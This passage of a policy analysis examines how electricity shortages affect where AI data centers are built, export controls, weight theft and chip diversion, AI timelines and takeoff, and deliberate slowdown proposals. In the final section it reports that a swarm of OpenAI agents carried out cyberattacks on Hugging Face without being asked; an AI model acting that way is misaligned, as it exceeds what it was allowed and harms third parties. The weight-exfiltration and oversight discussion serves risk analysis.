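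The Gulf could supply only part of the power that AI data centers may need. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). All the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, while the 100 GW that AI data centers may need worldwide by 2030 would use 876 TWh a year at full load. An Epoch AI author doubts that the Gulf was ever going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers.

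### Export licenses in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may receive advanced American chips. It has changed the rules twice since the summer of 2026.

| Country | License needed for advanced AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, except for approved users |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Nordic countries and India | No, unless a data center serves Chinese companies |
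| Malaysia | Yes, except for companies with US headquarters, which face reporting rules |

In July, BIS moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of close US allies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists who can now receive chips there without a license: UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI but not Anthropic. G42's campus will take years to build. The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts nine months, expiring on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026).

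Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. In November 2025, the Commerce Department had allowed Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. By SemiAnalysis's figure of 48,000 chips per 100 MW, each company's full allowance would need about 73 MW, a small fraction of the capacity either has announced.

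The second change took effect on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also introduced the license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

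The next day, President Trump threatened to stop American companies from building data centers abroad. He spoke of "tremendous penalties" (Los Angeles Times (2026), *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*) and a tax, but he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff and gave no details (Rainey (2026), *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*). Only Congress can impose a tax, and the threat contradicts his administration's policy in the UAE. But a company deciding whether to spend $50 billion on a gigawatt of data centers abroad has to allow for the chance that he will follow through.

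### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model with its safeguards removed. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | People and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | one person, days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | one person, weeks, $10,000 |
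| 3 | Criminal group or insider | ten people, months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work to reach, with help from national security agencies. Even a data center in Texas therefore can't reliably keep out a determined major power, so the added risk of building abroad depends on how much less secure a foreign site would be than a domestic one.

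Some protections work the same way anywhere. A developer can keep the weights encrypted in storage and decrypt them only inside the chips. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building. A thief could copy the terabyte of weights in a trillion-parameter model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. If the site could send out only one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, even if the thief used all of that bandwidth.

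Limiting outgoing bandwidth is difficult at a large inference site, which has to send a lot of data to its users. At about four bytes per token, one megabyte per second carries 250,000 tokens, enough for 2,500 users receiving 100 tokens per second each. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could power over 1,000 racks, each able to serve many users at once. Raising the limit to 100 megabytes per second would let an attacker copy the weights out in less than three hours. A network limit also would not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive.

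A host state has advantages that other attackers must work for. On its own territory, it has legal cover and can intercept communications, both of which are in RAND's description of a level 5 attacker. It can also compel local employees to cooperate, search the building, and tamper with equipment before the developer moves in. Encryption inside the chips makes these attacks harder, but a host with years of physical access can keep looking for a flaw. A site that reaches level 4 against other countries' spies may be much less secure against its own host.

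The UAE has promised to guard against this. The US government approved chip exports in November 2025 on condition that the UAE provide strict security, and the two governments jointly oversee the safeguards, Khaleej Times reports. The reports don't cover how well the safeguards would withstand an attack by the UAE's own intelligence services. Carnegie also raises concerns about Gulf governments' close ties with China, which could give Chinese agents easier access.

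BIS's November rule removed an export control that the Biden administration had written specifically for the weights of the most advanced models. BIS had never enforced that control, so little changed in practice. But a developer now needs a license to send certain chips to Saudi Arabia and faces no equivalent rule for the model that runs on them.

### Pressure from the host and diverted chips

A host government could also seize a data center, or threaten to. At Patel's price, a 5 GW campus would contain about $250 billion of chips, buildings and equipment. Carnegie compares the possible leverage to that of oil exporters, arguing that a country or bloc that could credibly switch off even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could do real harm to others.

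Seizure seems unlikely in the UAE, because the country would have a lot to lose. Its direct investments in the United States are worth over $1 trillion, according to the Commerce Department. It would also need American companies for replacement chips and new models, and by most estimates the seized chips would be worth little after about five years. But a government can apply pressure without seizing anything, for example by slowing the permits for the next building or asking for a share of the computing at a low price. A company with billions of dollars of equipment in the country would find it hard to refuse.

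Diversion is a more immediate problem because it has already happened. Rainey reports that Nvidia processors have turned up in China despite the law against selling them there. Smugglers can ship chips from a country with looser controls, and a Chinese company can avoid smuggling by renting chips abroad over the internet.

The November rule addresses both methods. For remote access, the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing performance. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips draw roughly one megawatt, which is tiny compared with the power a frontier training run needs.

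Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because the rule counts linked data centers as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data center that starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Exporters must obtain information about who owns or controls a data center's customers. If the data center won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

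Enforcement is harder, since BIS depends on foreign operators to describe their customers honestly. Electricity records could help detect physical smuggling, though they can't be used to identify who is using the chips remotely. A Malaysian site that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 MW for computing when busy, so a much lower reading would suggest that some chips have left or were never installed. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use.

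Chip diversion is probably a smaller risk at a gigawatt campus under joint oversight than at dozens of small sites with unfamiliar owners. The risk of weight theft may be greater at the large campus, because it is more likely to run the best models.

### What the 2026 war did to data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. In March, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Epoch AI reports that Iran also attacked Oracle facilities and that the strikes on Amazon interrupted its cloud services. None of the sites was an AI data center, according to Epoch. On March 31, Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 American companies in the region as "legitimate targets", including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, according to the Asia Society. The Guard also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE.

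These attacks confirmed Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis's prewar warning that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centers (Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*). CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* points out that an enemy could disrupt a data center without hitting it, by attacking its power supply or the undersea cables that pass through the narrow strait between Yemen and Africa.

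In April, during a two-week ceasefire, Epoch AI expected that a long war would do limited damage to the global AI industry. It rated the risk to Gulf data centers as medium to high and the risk to Gulf investment as high. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz had cut the oil exports that fund the region's investments abroad. But Gulf investment in AI was tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending might soon exceed $1 trillion.

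Carnegie estimated that a data center in the UAE would be worth 1.7% less than one in the United States if the war were short, with a six-month delay and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital costs. If the war were long, with a one-year delay and insurance at 1%, the data center would be worth 7.8% less.

Those insurance assumptions may be too low. Carnegie cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that buys one year of coverage, fully insuring a $50 billion, one-gigawatt data center would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 2.6 times the cost of electricity for its computing equipment at $110 per MWh. Companies would probably insure only part of the site, and prices should fall if peace holds.

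The Iran war doesn't seem to have ended the Gulf's plans. The UAE received its first advanced AI chips in May, and *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri et al.) found that the richest Gulf states were pressing ahead. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said it was misguided to declare their AI ambitions over (Soliman, 2026, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*). The ambassador said the UAE was reviewing its data centers and power plants and would "harden what needs hardening" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*).

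The war helped the UAE get more chips. When BIS eased export controls on the UAE in July, it cited the country's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran. That alliance also makes the UAE's data centers a more attractive target for Iran.

The war also raised the cost of building data centers in other countries that might relieve an American power shortage. By April, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70%, while American prices stayed flat because American gas export terminals were already full. If electricity prices rose by the same percentage in parts of Europe that were already paying $250 per MWh, the added cost for a gigawatt of data center capacity would equal 14 to 20% of its yearly rent. Epoch AI thought an increase of that size could stop some planned projects. Existing data centers would keep running because their owners have already paid for the chips.

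### Partners, rivals and a coalition of democracies

Supporters of foreign sites argue that hosting American data centers will make countries depend on American technology, and that countries the United States turns away will buy from China. The ambassador described the UAE as "all in on American tech".

The threat of Chinese competition is limited for now. Carnegie estimates that China will make only 1 to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, presumably counting American designs made in Taiwan. Since the chips sold worldwide in 2026 need 21 to 23 GW, China's output is equivalent to less than half a gigawatt. That wouldn't fill even the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, and Chinese companies want every chip China makes. The threat will grow if Chinese production catches up, and relationships formed now might matter then.

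Carnegie argues that the United States can't supply the world's AI computing alone, because power is limited, opposition to data centers is growing, and many countries require companies to process certain data locally. It warns against relying heavily on the Gulf and instead proposes a loose coalition of democracies, in which Canada could contribute hydropower, northern Europe wind power and a cool climate, and Australia solar power. The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China, but together with its major allies and India, it generates well more than China.

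Members would approve each other's data center projects faster, cooperate on securing AI models, and agree on common standards for reporting incidents. At home, Carnegie wants governments to shorten the waits for approval and grid connections instead of subsidizing electricity, since a profitable data center doesn't need public money.

Building in allied countries such as Norway would reduce the risks of seizure and attack, since Norway is much less likely than the UAE to face drone strikes or to put pressure on an American company. The main drawback is that construction is slow. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its program for large AI data centers, and a year later nobody had started building. All of Europe's major AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than the New Carlisle data center. Finland and Canada did best among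 the allies in the model, but Finland has transmission bottlenecks. A company that needs a gigawatt in 2028 may still have to choose between Texas and Abu Dhabi.

Critics of Gulf sites say that the United States would be accepting a lasting loss of control to solve a temporary power shortage. How long the loss would last depends on whether it involves chips or model weights. Chips wear out or become obsolete, and the host needs American permission to replace them, so the United States regains some control over the hardware each time. Stolen weights can't be recovered, although they lose commercial value as better models appear. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

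The power shortage may ease within a few years as manufacturers make more engines and fuel cells. The case for accepting the security risks of building abroad is therefore weak if developers can get the same power in Texas a year later, and strongest if American restrictions last.

### Serving models abroad and training them at home

A compromise is to use foreign sites only for inference and keep training in the United States. Inference is easier to move, and it suits the Gulf's plans to sell AI services to nearby countries. A company that moved 1 GW of inference to Abu Dhabi would free enough power at home for one of the largest training runs EPRI expected for 2028, provided it could free all of that power at a single site.

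Training models at home and using foreign sites only to run them keeps research, training data and unreleased models out of the host country's reach. But a site that runs a model must have its weights, so a company that serves its best model abroad exposes the file a thief would most want. To protect it, the company would have to serve older or smaller models from foreign sites and answer harder requests from home. Many requests don't need the best model, and an answer sent from across an ocean arrives only a fraction of a second later. Customers whose governments require local processing would be affected most, because they would have to accept a weaker model.

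Reinforcement learning makes it harder to keep training at home while allowing inference abroad. A developer short of power would be tempted to have foreign sites generate the model's practice attempts, since that work looks like inference, but those sites would need regular copies of the newest, unreleased weights. A rule that allowed inference abroad without addressing this practice would fail to protect the models that most need protection.

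Chips at a site labeled for inference can also train models. A host that seized even the first 200 MW of capacity in Abu Dhabi would have enough power for one of the largest training runs of 2025, but it would also need the software and people to carry it out.

Limiting foreign data centers to inference works best against theft, and only if the company keeps its strongest models at home. It offers little protection against drones or chip diversion, though a company can redirect users from a damaged inference site more easily than it can replace a damaged training cluster. US chip rules don't currently require either measure. They distinguish between buyers and countries but not between training and serving a model, so companies under pressure to find more power will largely decide for themselves which weights to send abroad.

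## What an electricity bottleneck would mean for AI timelines, takeoff and safety

A shortage of electricity would delay more capable AI only to the extent that progress depends on more computation. Progress also comes from better algorithms, which need less computation to reach the same result. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs a third as much computation therefore triples effective compute without more chips or power.

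### How long a thousandfold gain would take

When both factors grow at steady rates, the time needed for a thousandfold gain in effective computation is

years = ln 1,000 ÷ ln(yearly growth in training computation × yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective computation then grows 15-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes about 2.6 years. If power stops growing and chips get 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, effective computation grows only 4.2-fold a year. The same gain then takes about 4.8 years, so the power shortage delays it by a little over two years.

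*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how computation relates to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The estimate implies that a thousandfold increase in computation adds about 45 points, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026.

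The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than it appears in the model. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, the first stage of training an AI model on a large dataset, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all stages together. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a growth rate of 4.8-fold a year for training computation, but part of that growth came from longer training runs, and the rate for runs of a fixed length was 3.2-fold.

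A power shortage could also slow the algorithms themselves. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that computation for experiments is the only input that matters. After a period of adjustment, their model gives

growth rate of algorithms = constant × growth rate of computation for experiments

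Growth rates here are logarithms of the yearly multiple. If all computation grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold, the growth rates of computation and algorithmic progress would both fall to 21% of their old level (ln 1.4 ÷ ln 4.8). Algorithms that used to improve threefold a year would improve only 1.27-fold.

The table shows how many years a thousandfold gain would take. The third row uses the 1.5-fold yearly growth in power that construction plans imply for the largest site.

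| Growth in training computation | Algorithms 3x a year, unaffected | Algorithms 3x, slowing with computation | Algorithms 10x a year, unaffected | Algorithms 10x, slowing with computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8x (recent trend) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3.2x (runs stop getting longer) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2.1x (power grows 1.5x a year) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1.4x (power stops growing) | 4.8 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 8.3 |

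If power stopped growing, the gain could take from 2.6 to 12 years, depending on unsettled assumptions about algorithms. The lower figure matches the recent trend with threefold algorithmic progress. Forecasts of how much an electricity shortage would delay AI therefore depend mostly on how much algorithmic progress they assume.

Algorithmic progress probably depends on both experiments and researchers. Whitfill and colleagues give a version of their model that includes both. If the two count equally and the number of researchers keeps tripling each year, algorithms would still improve 1.8-fold a year with fixed power. The thousandfold gain would then take about 7.4 years. AI systems could supply some of those researchers, but they would need electricity too.

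The power supply for AI is also unlikely to stop growing completely, because the world seems to be adding around 20 GW a year for it. Even with a fixed supply, a company could give more of its power to training. Final training runs used about 7% of OpenAI's computing in 2024. Raising that share to 28% would quadruple the size of a run once, which would cut the 4.8 years to 3.8 but leave less computing for experiments or customers.

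### What forecasts assume about computation after 2028

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that training computation will keep growing four- to fivefold a year until the end of the decade, so the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. It lists energy or chip shortages, regulation and a change in investor sentiment as credible reasons for a slowdown.

That forecast requires companies to devote a far larger share of the world's computing to single training runs. Epoch AI expected installed computing to grow only 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. If a run at the start of that period used 2.5% of the total, one at the end would use nearly 40%, unless runs also became longer. At the newer growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the share would be about 20%, which is still a lot for one company to devote to one model.

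Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for many more years. According to Epoch AI, training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs account for roughly a third of all scaling since 2018. Epoch argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. From the 4.8-fold and 3.2-fold trends, it estimates a later turning point, around March 2029, with a range from early 2028 to late 2030. Either way, growth in training computation may slow before 2030 even with plenty of electricity. The second row of the table is therefore a better baseline than the first for judging a power shortage at the end of the decade.

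Whitfill and colleagues instead used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which its computing power grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR of how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person would need, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. On the historical trend, AI would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress would have to come after the slowdown begins.

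As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses nearly the same algorithms at every size. The time horizon rose steadily with training computation over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains flattened somewhat at the top. This supports the link between computation and capability but doesn't test the more important assumption, that algorithmic progress would slow if growth in computation did.

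The projected dates are outdated because Whitfill and colleagues extended a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, while several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. At one doubling every four months, time horizons would reach a working month, or about 167 hours, in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since making that projection. A power shortage in 2029 would still delay progress beyond month-long tasks.

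Other forecasts model the automation of research directly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier examples, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both estimate how much effective computation AI would need to perform all the tasks in AI research. The share of tasks that AI can already do then helps set the pace of further progress, together with the computation available for experiments and for running AI researchers. In models like these, a power shortage slows progress by leaving less computation for training the next model, testing ideas and running the AI systems that propose them.

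### Takeoff on fixed hardware

Takeoff is the period after AI begins to do most AI research, and people disagree about how fast AI would advance during it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two feedback loops that could speed it up. In the software loop, a more capable model can find better algorithms, which make the next model more capable. In the financial loop, a more capable model can earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. An electricity limit would largely stop the financial loop, because additional chips can't run without power. The dispute is over whether the software loop alone could drive rapid progress on fixed hardware.

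Skeptics say that ideas need testing and tests need computation, so a million AI researchers would all be waiting for the same chips. The usual reply is that so many researchers could choose and design their experiments much more carefully, and learn more from small ones.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and research computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. As the price of computing fell relative to wages, the companies used much more computing per employee, which implied an elasticity of 2.58. But experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw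 computation, the elasticity was about zero.

These estimates imply very different outcomes. Suppose AI increases research labor 100-fold while computing power stays fixed, and both inputs start with equal weight. Total research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but doesn't rise at all if it is zero.

Whitfill and Wu are right to be cautious about both results. They had only 27 observations and assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, at every company and in every year. If that ratio changed much over the decade, either estimate could be badly wrong. Easy substitution alone also wouldn't cause an explosion, because each improvement would have to speed up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

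In their second model, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the ratio of research computing to the size of the largest models. That ratio need not fall if a power shortage slows the growth of both equally. Algorithms would then improve about as fast as before, although AI researchers couldn't speed up that improvement much. So even if fixed hardware would prevent an intelligence explosion, it wouldn't necessarily slow ordinary progress.

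Cunningham and colleagues propose a test of whether the software loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with training computation and the number of human researchers held constant, which is close to what a strict power limit would do. In simplified form, the condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming both have tripled each year, the return is 1. A model gains 6.5 ECI points when effective computation grows about 2.7-fold. On these numbers, each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

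The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The test identifies what to measure, but the present data can't rule out a takeoff on fixed hardware.

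A takeoff might stall even after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at half of a chip's potential can only double in speed, so some kinds of improvement are limited. People may also remain necessary for part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the tasks only humans can do limit overall progress. In that model, making AI more efficient gets more work from the same chips, while making it more capable reduces the number of human-only tasks. A power shortage would push companies toward more efficient models first. The paper leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments, so it doesn't show how these would interact with the human bottleneck.

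### Chips and algorithms that wait for power

Some people worry about an overhang, in which an electricity shortage would only postpone progress and then release it all at once. Companies might keep buying chips they couldn't run and switch them on together when power arrived. Capabilities would then jump, leaving less time to react than steady growth would have.

For the industry as a whole, the jump would probably be modest. By the estimates used earlier, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 would need about 57 GW. Suppose manufacturers then sell enough chips to use another 30 GW a year for two years, but only 20 GW of new power becomes available each year. At the end of 2028, about 97 GW of chips would be running and 20 GW would be waiting. Switching on the waiting chips would add 21% to the computing power in use, about as much as the world's AI computing power now grows in ten weeks.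 The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the waiting chips would be the newest.

A single company could see a bigger jump. If it had as many chips waiting for power as running, powering them all would double its computing. The computing used in training runs has recently doubled about every five months. But a company gives up at least $10 billion a year in rent for each gigawatt of chips it leaves idle, so few would build up such a stock on purpose. Power also tends to arrive one site at a time. A sudden change in the law, such as the end of a construction ban covering several states, would make permits available rather than electricity, and builders would still need months or years to use them.

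Algorithms are a more likely source of an overhang, since they cost almost nothing to store and don't wear out. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. Their appendix gives an extreme version:

capability = min(algorithms, computation) × computation

In a simplified example, algorithm quality, computation and capability all start at 1. If AI researchers improve the algorithms 100-fold but computation stays at 1, capability doesn't change. If computation then rises tenfold, capability rises to 100, whereas with the old algorithms it would have reached only 10. Real algorithms surely depend less on scale than this. Still, a long power shortage combined with automated research could produce many improvements whose effects nobody would see until a larger data center opened. Developers could look for these improvements by testing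 new methods at several scales and checking whether the benefit grows.

### More time and fewer places to watch

The main safety argument for a power limit is that it would give safety researchers more time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the general case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can now learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

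An electricity shortage might provide that much time. If training runs stop getting longer, slower growth in power at the largest site would delay a thousandfold gain by three months to two years (second and third rows of the table). Researchers could use the time to study existing models, which doesn't require a gigawatt campus. Legislators could use it too, since passing a law often takes more than a year.

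But safety research also uses computing. When each megawatt-hour can support $900 to $1,200 in computing rental income, companies have an obvious reason to cut experiments that earn nothing. A shortage could give safety researchers more time but fewer chips, unless companies or governments reserved some capacity for them.

A power limit might also make AI easier to supervise. A gigawatt data center needs permits, large transformers and a gas pipeline or grid connection, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. If only a few such sites can host the largest training runs, a regulator knows where to send inspectors. An agency could require safety measures as a condition of the power connection, although the permits described earlier cover only air pollution and the grid.

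This works only for the largest runs. Epoch AI's design for a distributed run would use 10 GW to provide 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 1e26 FLOP is 500 times smaller, so similar chips could complete it in the same time with 20 MW, an ordinary load for a data center. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, the same run would need about 5 MW four years later. Epoch AI expects the number of models above 1e26 FLOP to rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warns that so many models could make the threshold hard to use in regulation.

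Electricity use also reveals little about what a site is doing. A utility might notice the sudden jumps in demand from a large synchronized training run, but batteries like xAI's smooth them out, and a company would want such batteries even if it had nothing to hide.

### How scarcity could make AI harder to control

Companies that can't get power at one large site have other options, most of which make supervision harder. They can build abroad, where theft and seizure are greater risks. They could also split a training run across several smaller sites if methods like Decoupled DiLoCo work at full scale. An inspector supervising a split run would have to identify both the sites and the network that joins them.

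Scarce power also raises the reward for efficiency. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the power needed for a given model to a third, for small developers as well as large ones. Governments can control chip designs at the few factories that make them, but a better algorithm may fit in a short document, and employees can take it with them to another company. A shortage that led companies to find such gains sooner could therefore put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people, even while it held back the largest models. Companies have strong reasons to look for these gains anyway, so the shortage would be only part of the cause.

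The effect on competition with China depends on timing. An American power shortage wouldn't slow Chinese developers, who have electricity but lack chips. In 2026 this hardly matters because the gap in chips is so wide. China's chip output for the year is equivalent to less than half a gigawatt, so if a shortage cut yearly American additions from 15 GW to 7 GW, they would still be more than 14 times China's output. But if Chinese output doubled every year, it would approach 8 GW a year by 2030. That would be hard to achieve without EUV machines, but growth on that scale would matter much more if the American shortage lasted.

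An electricity shortage that shrinks American companies' lead matters more for safety if they would have used that lead to slow down near the most dangerous stage, because it takes away some of the time they were counting on. If they would race ahead regardless, a smaller lead does less harm to safety, though it may still matter for military or political reasons.

### An accidental limit and a deliberate one

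In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to deliberately slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

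Amodei followed this on November 30 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. It proposes, among other things, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

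Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what such measures would achieve in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). His estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
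| Waiting period of 14 days throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The last row shows that postponing a large run by six weeks achieves little in this model if research continues in the meantime. A power shortage that only kept companies from building one enormous training site might therefore delay dangerous capabilities much less than its effect on the largest run would suggest. A shortage that also reduced experiments and the number of AI researchers would matter far more.

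Lifland would prefer to limit the computation that companies use for AI research, which would slow the feedback that Amodei fears while preserving the useful services people get from AI. An electricity shortage would also limit computation, but the company would decide what to cut. A developer short of power could turn away customers and keep its automated researchers running, particularly if it expected them to give it a decisive lead. The shortage would then reduce those services while doing little to slow the feedback.

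A physical limit has the advantage of not depending on anyone's cooperation. A voluntary commitment needs evaluators to verify it, and a law needs politicians willing to pass it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A company that can't get a transformer has to wait, whatever political leaders or its chief executive think about safety. But the limit applies only where transformers are scarce, and nobody can tighten it when a dangerous model appears or relax it once researchers have solved a problem.

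Neither kind of limit is likely to last as long as some people think necessary, and power companies are working to end the electricity shortage as fast as they can. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States couldn't manage alone without losing its lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

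An electricity shortage could make it easier for AI companies to agree to deliberate pacing, since a company that lacks the electricity for its next large training run gives up little by promising to wait. For the same reason, such a promise may be weak evidence of restraint. Evaluators with employee-like access could check whether the company had the chips and electricity to start sooner.

A deliberate pause can also end faster than a power shortage. A company that pauses a training run by choice usually keeps its chips running for customers or research, and could move them back to training within days. In a power shortage, more computing has to wait for construction, so an overhang is less of a concern than in a deliberate pause. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would be inside the company when training resumed, whereas a power shortage can end without evaluators present.
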